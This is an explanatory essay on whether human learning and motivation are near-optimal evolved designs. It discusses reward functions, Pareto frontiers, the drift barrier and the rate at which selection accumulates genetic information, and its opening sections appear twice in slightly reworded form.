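# Are human learning and motivation near-optimal designs, and can engineering surpass them?

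## What would it mean for human learning or motivation to be near-optimal?

The human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms and runs on some 10 to 20 watts, yet within a couple of decades it learns a language, the layout of a city and a trade. Natural selection produced both the brain and the hungers, fears and pleasures that determine what people make the effort to learn. Some writers think the brain is so close to the best possible learning machine that engineers can do little more than copy it. Others think it is the first arrangement that happened to work, found by a slow and blind search, and expect engineers to far surpass it. The first view is called near-optimality, and much of the disagreement comes from people using that word for different claims.

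### A child and a hot stove

A two-year-old reaches for a glowing stove ring, touches it and howls. The next day she stops a foot short of it.

Her *motivation system*, the innate machinery that determines what counts as good or bad for the learner, made the burn bad. Nobody taught her that pain is bad, and she could not have worked it out through intelligence alone. She was born with circuits that treat it as bad. Her *learning architecture* is the structure and rules by which a system changes with experience during its lifetime. It connected the burn with the orange glow rather than the floor tiles, and changed what she did next. Part of it is the *learning rule*, the procedure that adjusts connections after each experience.

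Learning and motivation can each fail without the other. A few children inherit a condition that leaves them unable to feel pain. They learn as well as anyone but still burn themselves, because they have no motive to avoid it. A child who felt pain but couldn't learn from it would also keep burning herself. We therefore have to judge human learning and motivation separately, since the quality of one is little evidence of the quality of the other.

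Chen and Macosko (2026) divide the brain in a similar way in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a review that has not been peer-reviewed. They assign learning to the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and hippocampus, and group the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum into what they call the steering subsystem. Their evidence comes from atlases of mouse brain cells, in which the learning regions largely repeat the same cell types while the steering regions contain a great many specialised ones. This is what one would expect if the learning regions were general-purpose and the steering regions produced a long list of particular drives and reflexes.

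Researchers disagree about how much of the learning side is inborn. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that the cortex learns more or less from scratch, and he counts Steven Pinker and most evolutionary psychologists among his opponents. The distinction holds either way. An inborn head start on the learning side is a *prior*, which is what a learner is disposed to expect before it has seen any data. A child disposed to blame a burn on the thing she touched, rather than on the song on the radio, has a good prior and needs fewer burns to learn what to avoid.

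Engineers build the same division into machines that learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. They write a *reward function*, the rule that turns what happens to an agent into a number it learns to increase. For AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, the rule was plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. The human reward function is much longer. Among aversions alone, Chen and Macosko list pain, hunger, thirst, itch, nausea, bitter tastes, loneliness and embarrassment. Each is an *innate drive*, one component of the reward function that evolution built in.

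The list is long because a signal based only on survival and reproduction would come too late. As Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* points out, an animal that had to learn from its own death could not use the lesson. Selection therefore favoured *proxies*, easily sensed quantities that stand in for what matters. Heat on the fingertips, for example, is a proxy for tissue damage, which in turn affects the chance of having grandchildren.

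On the second day the child stops when she sees the glow, before anything hurts, because she has acquired a *value function*, which is an estimate, made before the outcome is known, of how much reward will follow from the present situation. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, gives an example from chess in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). A player who loses a piece knows he has blundered without finishing the game. Sutskever suspects that evolution hard-coded part of the human value function in the form of emotions. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions to brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but needed hours to choose his socks. One patient described from memory is weak evidence, but the case is a reason not to draw the line between the two systems too neatly, since some of what steers a choice in advance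 may be inborn.

Sutskever adds that anything a learner can do with a value function, it can also do without one, but more slowly. This is a claim about efficiency, which can mean at least two things here. A learner is more *sample-efficient* if it needs less experience to reach a given skill, and more *compute-efficient* if it needs less calculation. Improving one often reduces the other. A chess student who plays one game a week and spends the rest of the week reviewing it will learn more from each game than one who plays fifty and never reviews them, but will also do far more thinking per game.

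### Best at what, within what limits, against which rivals?

A design is *near-optimal* if it comes close to the best achievable for a stated objective, under stated constraints, among a stated set of alternatives. In symbols, let J(d) measure how well a design d meets the objective, and let D be the set of alternatives that respect the constraints. Then d is near-optimal if the gap between J(d) and the highest J in D is small. "Optimal" is undefined until J and D are specified. It also matters what counts as small, because someone who counts in powers of ten would call a design close to the limit even if it used five times the energy it needed.

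Whether a design is near-optimal depends on the objective. Selection tends to increase *inclusive fitness*, the success of an individual's genes, counted through its own offspring and those of its relatives. An engineer may instead want contracts translated or shirts folded. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, a chapter on human enhancement, imagine a mediocre technician who could never design a car but can turn a new BMW into a crude device for collecting rain. The car has improved as a rain collector. Jacob Cannell's online essay *Brain Efficiency* is the fullest defence of the brain as a near-optimal machine, but he concedes in a footnote that the brain looks quite inefficient at multiplying large numbers. His case is about tasks such as vision, which our ancestors needed to survive.

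The brain evolved under severe constraints. Cannell assumes it has 10 watts of power, while Bostrom and colleagues estimate that it uses about a fifth of the body's energy, or roughly 20 watts for an adult at rest. The skull has to fit through a birth canal that walking upright keeps narrow, and the instructions for building the brain have to fit in a genome. The brain also has only one lifetime to learn in, which Cannell estimates at about 10 billion steps of a fifth of a second each.

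Some of these limits have since moved. The brain uses about 60% of a newborn's metabolic energy, which is hard for a hungry mother to supply but much easier where food is plentiful, and caesarean sections have loosened the limit on head size. A brain that was the best available under the old limits may not be the best under the new ones. A data centre doesn't have to fit in a skull, and it draws megawatts. Whether to hold it to the brain's limits on size and energy depends on what one wants to know. Someone who only wants the most capable system may choose the data centre even if the brain does more per unit of energy.

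People who call a design near-optimal most often leave out which alternatives they are comparing it with. The alternatives might be designs a few mutations away, every possible arrangement of neurons, or every machine that physics permits. A design that beats all its near neighbours is a *local optimum*, which means that no small change improves it, though a distant design may be better. Cannell compares the brain with "conventional" learning machines and excludes exotic hardware. For motivation, Byrnes sorts drives into three groups in *Two subsystems*, an instalment of the same series: drives that may be essential to any general intelligence, such as curiosity; the remaining human drives, such as the drive to be kind to one's friends; and anything else a programmer might write in. Calling human drives near-optimal means very little unless we specify whether the alternatives include the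 third group.

### A brain and two machines

Most designs have to do more than one job, in which case there may be no single best design. Suppose three learners can all master the same skill. The figures are invented.

| Learner | Power | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 W | 1,000 |
| Machine A | 2,000 W | 100 |
| Machine B | 2,000 W | 1,000 |

The brain needs as many trials as machine B but only a hundredth of the power. It *dominates* B, meaning that it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, so someone who cares only about these two measures has no reason to choose B. Neither the brain nor machine A dominates the other, because A needs a tenth as many trials as the brain but a hundred times as much power. Both lie on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of designs that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on another.

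Which learner is better depends on the use. If every failed trial wrecks an aircraft, machine A is easily the better choice. If the learner has to run on a small solar panel, A will not switch on. If trials take equally long, A uses ten times as much energy in total to reach the skill (2,000 × 100 against 20 × 1,000), though the difference might not matter to a firm with cheap electricity. So the brain can be on the frontier and still do much worse than a machine on the one measure the customer cares about.

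A place on the frontier is also easier to get than it sounds. If the table had a column for purchase price and B were the cheapest of the three, B would be back on the frontier. Adding a measure tends to put more designs on the frontier and rarely removes one.

Biologists have a reason to expect evolved creatures to be near such a frontier. *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space* treats a body as a list of trait values, v, with a performance pᵢ(v) at each of k tasks. Fitness is F(v) = f(p₁(v), …, pₖ(v)), where f increases with each performance. A dominated design therefore has lower fitness than the one that dominates it, however the environment weights the tasks, and selection should remove it. The weights determine only where on the frontier a species settles. Lizards, for example, trade speed against endurance. *Evolutionary tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the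 morphology of ammonite shells* calls the extreme that is best at a single task an archetype, and a species for which that task matters most should end up close to it.

However, selection can remove a dominated design only if a better one appears among the available variants. The mathematics therefore gives a reason to check whether brains are on the frontier, but it doesn't show that they are.

Being well suited to one task may also make a person miserable. *Chronic pain is linked to a resting-state neural archetype that optimizes learning from punishments* (2025) applies the same framework to patterns of brain activity, and its title states the finding.

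### Three claims under one name

The modest version of the claim is that people who meddle with an evolved system they do not understand tend to make it worse. Bostrom and Sandberg made this case about human enhancement in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). In the later chapter, Bostrom and colleagues turn it into a challenge to explain why a supposedly beneficial change has not already evolved. For instance, caffeine and modafinil let people sleep less, but they advise caution because sleep has several functions that nobody fully understands.

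This claim is at least as much about the ignorance of the person making changes as about the quality of the design. Forty-year-old payroll software also breaks when a newcomer edits it, without being optimal. The claim also concerns changes to a working brain, and someone who builds a learner from scratch has no working system to break. Bostrom and colleagues themselves expect that more advanced technology will make it more reasonable to think people can improve on evolution.

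A stronger claim is that human learning or motivation is on the Pareto frontier under biological constraints. Cannell defends this claim for learning, concluding that the brain is "about as efficient as any conventional learning machine" given its power, size and 10 billion steps. This conclusion rests partly on an estimate that the brain's energy use is within about a factor of ten of the physical limit. Bostrom and colleagues give a reason to dispute the stronger claim, which is that evolution may never have produced a trait that would have been beneficial even in the ancestral environment.

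Cannell's best evidence concerns energy, heat and the early stages of vision. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve those, in every animal with a brain, but very little time to improve language, so a good result for heat doesn't show that the brain handles language equally well. His essay also doesn't cover whether human drives are well chosen, so the claim about motivation has to be defended separately.

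The strongest claim is that no engineered system will do much better than people on any measure that matters. François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC puzzles to test reasoning from few examples, defends a version of it in a post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*: "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." He means how efficiently a system turns experience into the ability to handle new situations, and he thinks people already do this about as well as anything could. Towell and Byrnes both dispute the claim. Byrnes says brain-like algorithms could do everything people do "and potentially much more".

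The answer depends largely on what counts as "any measure that matters". Chollet accepts that machines will have more speed, more working memory and perfect recall, but says people can mostly get these from tools. Towell replies that a notebook can store five hundred variables but doesn't let anyone consider them all at once. He cites AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a machine that does something like considering that many variables together.

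He also invokes the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no method is best across all possible problems. I would give this argument less weight if it had to support the case on its own, because the theorem averages over every conceivable problem, including ones with no pattern to find, which nobody needs to solve.

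## What would it mean for human learning or motivation to be near-optimal?

The human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms and runs on some 10 to 20 watts, yet within a couple of decades it can learn a language, the layout of a city and a trade. Natural selection produced it, along with the hungers, fears and pleasures that determine what people make the effort to learn. Some writers hold that the brain is so close to the best possible learning machine that engineers can do little more than copy it. Others think it is just the first arrangement that happened to work, found by a slow and blind search, and expect engineers to far surpass it. The first view is called near-optimality, but people use the term for different claims, which causes much of the disagreement.

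### A child and a hot stove

A two-year-old reaches for a glowing stove ring, touches it and howls. The next day she stops a foot short of it.

Two kinds of machinery were at work. One made the burn bad. Nobody taught her that pain is bad, and she couldn't have worked it out by being clever; she was born with circuits that treat it that way. These circuits belong to her *motivation system*, the innate machinery that determines what counts as good or bad for the learner. The other machinery connected the burn with the orange glow, rather than with the floor tiles, and changed what she did next. This is her *learning architecture*, the structure and rules by which a system changes with experience during its lifetime. It includes the *learning rule*, the procedure that adjusts connections after each experience.

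Learning and motivation can fail independently. A few children inherit an inability to feel pain. They can learn as well as anyone and still burn themselves, because without pain they have no motive to avoid burns. A child who felt pain but learned nothing from it would also keep burning herself. So the human design has to do well on both, and doing well on one is little evidence of doing well on the other.

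Neuroscientists Chen and Macosko (2026) draw a similar line within the brain in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a review article that has not yet been peer reviewed. They assign learning to the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and hippocampus, and group the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum into what they call the steering subsystem. Their evidence comes from cell atlases of the mouse brain. The learning regions largely repeat the same cell types, while the steering regions contain a great many specialised ones. We would expect this pattern if the learning regions were general-purpose and the steering regions held many specific drives and reflexes.

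Researchers disagree about how blank the learning side is at birth. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that the cortex learns from scratch, and he counts Steven Pinker and most evolutionary psychologists among his opponents. The distinction holds either way. An inborn head start on the learning side is a *prior*, which is what a learner is disposed to expect before it has seen any data. A child disposed to blame a burn on the thing she touched, rather than on the song on the radio, has a good prior and needs fewer burns to learn what to avoid.

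Engineers build the same division into machines that learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. They write a *reward function*, a rule that turns what happens to an agent into a number the agent learns to increase. For AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, the rule was plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. The human reward function is much longer. Chen and Macosko list pain, hunger, thirst, itch, nausea, bitter tastes, loneliness and embarrassment, and those are only the aversions. Each is an *innate drive*, one component of the reward function that evolution built in.

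The list is long because a single "survive and reproduce" signal would come too late to learn from. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* points out that an animal that had to learn from its own death could never use the lesson. Selection therefore favoured *proxies*, easily sensed quantities that stand in for things that affect survival and reproduction. Heat on the fingertips, for example, is a proxy for tissue damage.

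On the second day the child stops when she sees the glow, before anything hurts, because she has acquired a *value function*, an estimate of how much reward will follow from the present situation. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, gives an example from chess in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025): a player who loses a piece can know that he has blundered without finishing the game. Sutskever suspects that emotions are also part of the human value function, hard-coded by evolution. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions to brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but needed hours to choose his socks. One patient, recalled from memory, is thin evidence, but it is a reason not to separate the two systems too neatly, since some of what steers a choice in advance may be inborn.

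Sutskever adds that a learner without a value function can do anything that a learner with one can, only more slowly. This is a claim about efficiency, which has at least two meanings here. *Sample efficiency* is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill, and *compute efficiency* is how little calculation it needs. Improving one often worsens the other. A chess student who plays one game on Saturday and studies it all week will learn more from each game than a clubmate who plays fifty and never reviews them, but will also do far more thinking per game.

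### Best at what, within what limits, against which rivals?

A design is *near-optimal* if it comes close to the best achievable for a stated objective, under stated constraints, among a stated set of alternatives. Let J(d) measure how well a design d meets the objective, and let D be the set of alternatives that satisfy the constraints. Then d is near-optimal when the gap between J(d) and the highest J in D is small. "Optimal" has no definite meaning until J and D are specified. "Small" also has to be defined. For example, a design that uses five times the minimum energy is near-optimal if being within a factor of ten is close enough.

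Whether a design is near-optimal depends on the objective. Selection tends to increase *inclusive fitness*, the success of an individual's genes, counted through its own offspring and those of its relatives. An engineer may instead want contracts translated or shirts folded. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), a chapter on human enhancement, describes a mediocre technician who could never design a car but can make a new BMW better at collecting rain by turning it into a crude device for that purpose. Even Jacob Cannell, whose online essay *Brain Efficiency* defends the brain as a near-optimal machine, concedes in a footnote that there is a strong case for its inefficiency at multiplying large numbers. His own case concerns tasks such as vision, on which the lives of human ancestors depended.

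The constraints on a brain are severe. Cannell uses a power budget of 10 watts, while Bostrom and colleagues put the brain's share at about a fifth of the body's energy use, or roughly 20 watts for an adult at rest. The skull has to fit through a birth canal that walking upright keeps narrow. The genome has to carry the instructions for building the brain. The brain also has only one lifetime to learn in, which Cannell estimates at about 10 billion steps of a fifth of a second each.

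Some of these limits have since changed. The brain uses about 60% of a newborn's metabolism, which is a heavy burden on a hungry mother but a light one where food is plentiful, and caesarean sections have loosened the limit on head size. A brain that was optimal under the old limits need not be optimal under the new ones. A data centre doesn't have to fit inside a skull and may draw hundreds of megawatts. Holding it to the brain's energy use makes sense when comparing efficiency, but someone who wants the most capable system may accept a less efficient one.

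When people call a design near-optimal, they most often leave out which alternatives they are comparing it with. The alternatives might be designs a few mutations away from the present one. A design that beats all of those is a *local optimum*, meaning that no small change improves it, though a distant design may be better. The alternatives might also be every possible arrangement of neurons, or every machine that physics permits. Cannell compares the brain with "conventional" learning machines and leaves out exotic hardware. For motivation, Byrnes sorts drives into three groups in *Two subsystems*, an instalment of the same series: those that may be essential to any general intelligence, such as curiosity; the remaining human drives, such as the drive to be kind to friends; and anything else a programmer might choose to write in. Calling human drives near-optimal means very little without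 specifying whether the comparison includes the third group.

### A brain and two machines

Most designs have to do more than one job, so there may be no single best design. Suppose three learners can all master the same skill. The figures are invented.

| Learner | Power | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 W | 1,000 |
| Machine A | 2,000 W | 100 |
| Machine B | 2,000 W | 1,000 |

The brain needs as many trials as machine B but only a hundredth of the power. It therefore *dominates* B, meaning that it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If only these two measures matter, there is no reason to choose B. Neither the brain nor machine A dominates the other, because A needs a tenth as many trials as the brain but a hundred times the power. Both lie on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of designs that nobody can improve on one measure without making them worse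 on another.

Which learner is better depends on what the user needs. If every failed trial wrecks an aircraft, machine A is much better because it needs fewer trials. If the learner has to run on a small solar panel, A won't work at all. If trials take equally long, A uses ten times as much energy in total to learn the skill (2,000 watts × 100 trials, against 20 watts × 1,000 trials for the brain), though a firm with cheap electricity might not notice. The brain can therefore be on the frontier and still do far worse than a machine on the one measure a particular user cares about.

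It is also easier to be on the frontier than it sounds. If we add purchase price as a measure and B is the cheapest of the three designs, B is back on the frontier. Adding a measure tends to put more designs on the frontier and rarely removes one.

Biologists have a reason to expect evolved creatures to be near such a frontier. *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space* treats a body as a list of trait values, v, with a performance pᵢ(v) at each of k tasks. Fitness is then F(v) = f(p₁(v), …, pₖ(v)), where f rises with every performance. A dominated design therefore has lower fitness than the design that dominates it, however much each task matters in the environment, so selection should remove the dominated one. The relative importance of the tasks determines only where on the frontier a species settles. Some lizards, for example, trade speed against endurance. *Evolutionary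 tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the morphology of ammonite shells* calls the design that is best at a single task an archetype, and a species for which that task matters most should end up close to it.

The argument has a gap because selection can remove a dominated design only if a better one appears among the available variants. The mathematics gives a reason to test whether brains are on the frontier, but it does not show that they are.

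A brain that is optimal for one task may also make a person miserable. *Chronic pain is linked to a resting-state neural archetype that optimizes learning from punishments* (2025) applies the same framework to patterns of brain activity at rest. The pattern that optimizes learning from punishments is linked to chronic pain.

### Three claims under one name

The modest claim is that people who meddle with an evolved system they do not understand often make it worse. Bostrom and Sandberg made this case about human enhancement in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), and in a later chapter Bostrom and colleagues turned it into a challenge to explain why a supposedly beneficial change has not already evolved. They advise caution about caffeine and modafinil, for instance, which help people stay awake, because sleep does important jobs that nobody fully understands.

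This claim is at least as much about the ignorance of the person making changes as about the quality of the design. Forty-year-old payroll software also breaks when a newcomer edits it, even though its design isn't optimal. The claim also covers only changes to a working brain, not building a learner from scratch. Bostrom and colleagues themselves expect that more advanced technology will make it more reasonable to think people can improve on evolution's designs.

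A stronger claim is that human learning or motivation is on the Pareto frontier under biological constraints. Cannell argues this for learning, concluding that the brain is "about as efficient as any conventional learning machine" can be given its power, its size and its 10 billion steps. This conclusion rests partly on an estimate that the brain's energy use is within about a factor of ten of the physical limit. Bostrom and colleagues give a reason to doubt the stronger claim: evolution may never have produced a trait that would have been beneficial even in the ancestral environment.

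Cannell's best evidence concerns energy, heat and the early stages of vision. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to work on those but very little time to work on language, so a good result for heat doesn't show that language learning is near-optimal. His essay also doesn't cover whether human drives are good ones, so the claim about motivation needs a separate argument.

The boldest claim is that no engineered system will do much better than people on any measure that matters. François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC puzzles to test reasoning from few examples, defends a version of it in a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*: "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." The ratio is how much ability to handle new situations a learner gets out of its experience, and Chollet thinks people are already close to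 the bound. Towell disputes the claim, and so does Byrnes, who writes that brain-like algorithms could do everything people do "and potentially much more".

Much depends on what counts as "any measure that matters". Chollet accepts that machines will have more speed, more working memory and perfect recall, but says people can mostly get these from tools. Towell answers that a notebook can store five hundred variables but doesn't let anyone consider them all at once. He gives AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of a machine that does consider that many together. He also cites the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no method is best across all possible problems. This is weaker support than AlphaFold, because the theorem covers every conceivable problem, including patternless ones that nobody needs to solve.

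The brain could also be on the frontier for learners that run on 10 watts even if the boldest claim is false. Cannell notes that neurons run about a million times slower than computer chips, and he argues that this speed suits the brain's energy budget. Engineers with a power station would not be limited to that budget.

### Proof, target and ceiling

Writers on AI also use humans as a benchmark, in ways that require different evidence. One use is as a *proof of possibility*. Byrnes observes that people start companies and reach the Moon without help from a more intelligent species, so algorithms that can do such things exist. One example is enough to show this, even if it is far from optimal, and it sets a lower bound on what a machine could do.

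Human learning can also serve as a *target* for AI. According to Asterisk, the brain was a "North Star" in the early years of modern deep learning, and DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing system borrowed from the way brains replay memories and learn from dopamine. By about 2020, many researchers had turned to scale instead. Sutskever was still using the older target when he told Patel in an interview that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Chollet had called for a yardstick of this kind in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), one that would allow comparisons between two systems and with humans. A target has to beat current machines at something, but that doesn't show how much further machines could improve after reaching it. Chess programmers, for example, stopped aiming at grandmasters long ago.

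Treating the human case as a *ceiling* requires a much stronger argument, one from physics or mathematics showing that nothing could do better. Cannell argues that if the brain fell short of the practical limits on energy efficiency by a factor of a million, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after machines matched people. If the brain is already close to those limits, Cannell argues, matching it will leave little room for improvement, and a sudden leap far beyond human ability (a "hard takeoff") becomes less likely. The shortcomings of today's machines are not evidence for a ceiling, since a learner can be far ahead of its rivals and still far below the limit.

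Human motivation can serve as a proof of what is possible, a target or a ceiling, and these uses differ more than they do for learning. Byrnes wants a reward function that would make an artificial agent care whether people live or die, and he says nobody knows how to write one. Human compassion proves that some combination of drives and upbringing can produce such care. The same drives also produce cruelty, which makes them a doubtful target. A programmer who can write in any drive has no obvious reason to treat the human ones as a ceiling.

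## How good a designer is natural selection?

Natural selection can bring brains close to the Pareto frontier only if better designs arise and then persist in the population. Either step can fail, and geneticists can estimate fairly precisely how often a better design is lost after it arises.

### A search without foresight

Natural selection acts on small differences among offspring, which arise from copying errors and the reshuffling of the parents' genes. Some offspring leave more descendants than others, partly because of these differences, so their gene variants become more common. The process then repeats in the next generation.

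The great strength of natural selection is that it tests designs under real conditions. An engineer's simulation of an eye leaves out whatever the engineer didn't think of, but a real eye has to work with dust in it, on a poor diet, for forty years. Any hidden drawback counts against it, even if nobody understands that drawback.

Natural selection gets very poor feedback, though. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on learning systems nested inside one another, compares it to running a business in which the owner makes millions of decisions and learns only whether the firm went bankrupt. A gazelle that dies at two may have had an excellent visual cortex but a bad leg, and its death counts against both. Good variants become common only after a great many animals have lived and died, so selection is slow and wastes experience. It has partly made up for this by producing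 brains, which learn within a lifetime from much richer feedback.

Natural selection also can't favour a mutation for its future benefits, so one that would help only alongside three others has to persist without that benefit until they appear. This may be why humans still have an appendix. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that our ancestors would have been better off without one, but a small appendix is more prone to inflammation than a large one, so each step towards losing it would have been harmful. A surgeon can avoid those steps by removing the whole appendix at once.

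Inheritance also limits what natural selection can achieve. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause a dangerous anaemia. It would be best if everybody had exactly one copy, but selection cannot maintain this, because when two people with one copy each have children, on average a quarter of the children inherit two.

### Improvements too small to keep

Even when a better variant appears, it can be lost by chance. If its first carrier has two children, there is a one in four chance that neither inherits it. This is an example of *genetic drift*, chance changes in how common a variant is. Geneticists measure the strength of drift by the *effective population size*, Ne, the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would drift as much as the real one. For humans the usual figure is about 10,000, far below the number of people alive, because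 it reflects a long ancestry in small populations.

Selection can reliably spread a helpful variant, or remove a harmful one, only if the variant's effect on fitness is larger than the strength of drift. Michael Lynch, an evolutionary geneticist at Arizona State University, named this limit the *drift barrier*. Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes (2022), in *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*, put the threshold at about 1/(2Ne) for diploid species, which carry two copies of each gene. With Ne = 10,000, that is 0.00005, or one extra surviving child in every 20,000.

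*GTDrift*, a database of drift and genome features across species, uses 1/Ne instead. The factor of two hardly matters, because the barrier is a slope and has no sharp edge. Motoo Kimura's standard formula shows this. Let s be the advantage that one copy of a variant gives (two copies give twice as much), and let the population size N equal Ne. The chance that a single new copy eventually takes over the population is

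u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

A neutral copy takes over once in 2N tries, here once in 20,000. The table compares other variants with that.

| Size of effect, s | Chance of takeover if helpful, relative to neutral | Chance of takeover if harmful, relative to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 1.1 times | 0.9 times |
| 0.00005 | 2.3 times | 0.3 times |
| 0.0005 | 20 times | practically nil |

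Helpful and harmful mutations whose effects are a tenth the size of the barrier have similar chances of spreading through the population. At the barrier, a harmful mutation still spreads about a third as often as a neutral one. Even at ten times the barrier, a helpful mutation has only one chance in a thousand of spreading, so it will usually disappear and have to arise again.

The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so a mutation that cut the brain's consumption by 1% would save 0.2% of the total. If we assume, generously, that fitness rises in proportion to the energy an animal saves, that advantage is forty times the barrier, and selection could favour it reliably. A mutation that cut the brain's consumption by 0.01% would give an advantage of only 0.002%, which is below the barrier. The human brain could therefore contain many small wastes. Removing a thousand of them would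 save roughly a tenth of the brain's energy, which is worth having, but a brain with that much waste could still be called near-optimal. Similarly, a change to the learning rule that let children talk a day sooner would have to be worth one extra child in 20,000 before selection could have much effect on it.

Effects this small are common. Lynch and colleagues cite studies, mostly of animals, that suggest 10 to 40% of mutations reduce fitness by less than 0.00001, well under the human threshold.

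Their own evidence comes from the maximum growth rates of 934 kinds of organism. Ribosomes build all of a cell's proteins, including their own, so a cell cannot double faster than its ribosomes can rebuild themselves. A bacterial ribosome and its helper proteins contain at most about 15,000 amino acids, and a ribosome adds about 12 a second, so the limit is one doubling roughly every 20 minutes, which the fastest-growing bacteria reach. Selection can evidently push a design to a physical limit when the population is vast and the trait being selected is growth rate.

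Animals do worse. Among eukaryotes that feed on other organisms (a group that includes animals and many single-celled species), the maximum growth rate falls about a hundredfold from the smallest species to the largest. Models based on physical constraints predict an even steeper fall. Lynch and colleagues propose that larger creatures have smaller effective populations, so selection fails to remove more of the mutations that slow their growth. This is a hypothesis that fits a correlation, and they don't claim that population size is the only cause.

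Other evidence points the same way. According to the review *Half a Century of Controversy*, the DNA sequences that switch genes on and off stay much the same in rodents, which have large effective populations, but decay quickly in primates. *Wanted*, a paper on biological noise, reports that population size accounts for about 80% of the variation in mutation rates across cellular life. *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection* makes the theoretical point that two species under identical selection can end up with different average traits merely because one has a smaller effective population. The pattern is much less certain among close relatives. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* questions whether the barrier explains differences within mammals, whose effective populations vary less. The barrier is therefore a good reason to think that primates are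 more sloppily designed than bacteria, but it is weak evidence about how people compare with mice.

Selection can also get round this barrier. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, simulated 40 organisms, each with a single copy of 1,000 genes. The better version of each gene gave an advantage of 1%. The barrier for a population of 40 single-copy organisms is 1/40, or 2.5%, so selection could not reliably fix the better version of any one gene. Yet the population settled with the better version at about two-thirds of the genes, where chance alone would give half. A random genome would almost never do so well across 1,000 genes.

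Thousands of genetic variants also influence human learning ability, so selection could have greatly improved it while leaving us with the worse version of a large minority of those variants.

### How many bits per generation?

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and can hold two bits, so the genome can hold at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. That is far too little to list every connection in a brain, a limit neuroscientists call the genomic bottleneck. Natural selection has added less information to the genome than it can hold, and theorists' estimates of how fast selection adds it have differed by a factor of thousands.

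In 1961, Kimura made the first estimate of how fast natural selection accumulates information. He reasoned that for one gene variant to replace another, carriers of the old variant have to leave fewer descendants, and that information accumulates in proportion to this reproductive loss. Assuming what he took to be a standard rate of evolution, he calculated about 0.29 bits per generation, or something like 100 million bits since the Cambrian period began some 500 million years ago.

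Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a result he first published in 1995, that the rate of information gain is typically a small fraction of a bit per generation, even with sexual reproduction. The blog post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives a looser limit of one bit per generation for a mammalian gene pool. Intuitively, if half of all offspring die, selection has made a choice between two halves, which is one bit.

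The physicist David MacKay thought that this underestimated the effect of sex. His textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003) describes a genome of G switches, whose fitness is the number of switches in the right position. In each generation the fitter half survives. Without sex, the population gains about one bit per generation. With sex, it can gain on the order of √G bits, which is 10,000 for a genome of 100 million switches. Shuffling two parents' switches spreads their children's fitness over a range proportional to √G, so keeping the fitter half raises the average by a fixed share of that range. The next round of shuffling restores the spread, whereas an asexual population has to wait for new mutations.

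MacKay's model makes assumptions that are very favourable to selection, because each switch helps independently of the others and the shuffling is complete. Andrews and Salzberg later generalised the model in *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*, partly to apply it to genetic algorithms, computer programs that search by mutation and mating.

Part of the quarrel concerned what to count as a bit. Hledík and colleagues define the information in a genome by how far selection has moved the probabilities of different outcomes away from what drift and mutation alone would produce:

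D = Σ ψ(u) log₂(ψ(u)/φ(u)),

where ψ(u) is the probability of outcome u with selection and φ(u) its probability without. If selection dictates the exact letter at n positions and ignores the rest, D is 2n bits, as one would hope. They then prove that D for the population as a whole cannot grow by more than kNC per generation. N is the population size. C measures how unequally individuals reproduce, and it equals one bit when half the population leaves all the offspring. The factor k is 2 when both parents undergo selection.

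The older limits amounted to C alone, so the new ceiling is higher by a factor of about N. Kimura and Worden had modeled strong selection without chance. If selection must guarantee that one new variant takes over at once, only its carriers can breed, and the population gains one bit per unit of cost. Weak selection has a much lower cost per bit, because a single early death can slightly change the odds at thousands of genes together.

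The next table sets these rates against a tenth of the genome's capacity, 600 million bits. The last column is plain arithmetic.

| Estimate | Bits per generation | Generations to store 600 million bits |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura | 0.29 | 2 billion |
| One-bit limit | 1 | 600 million |
| Hledík and colleagues, with Ne = 10,000 and C = 0.03 | 600 | 1 million |
| MacKay, with sex and 600 million switches | about 24,000 | roughly 25,000 |

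Hledík and colleagues say that their million-generation case probably never happened. Some selection was strong and therefore inefficient, and selection that changed direction would have undone earlier gains. Their proof shows that the one-bit limit is not a general law, but the true rate could still be anywhere below the ceiling.

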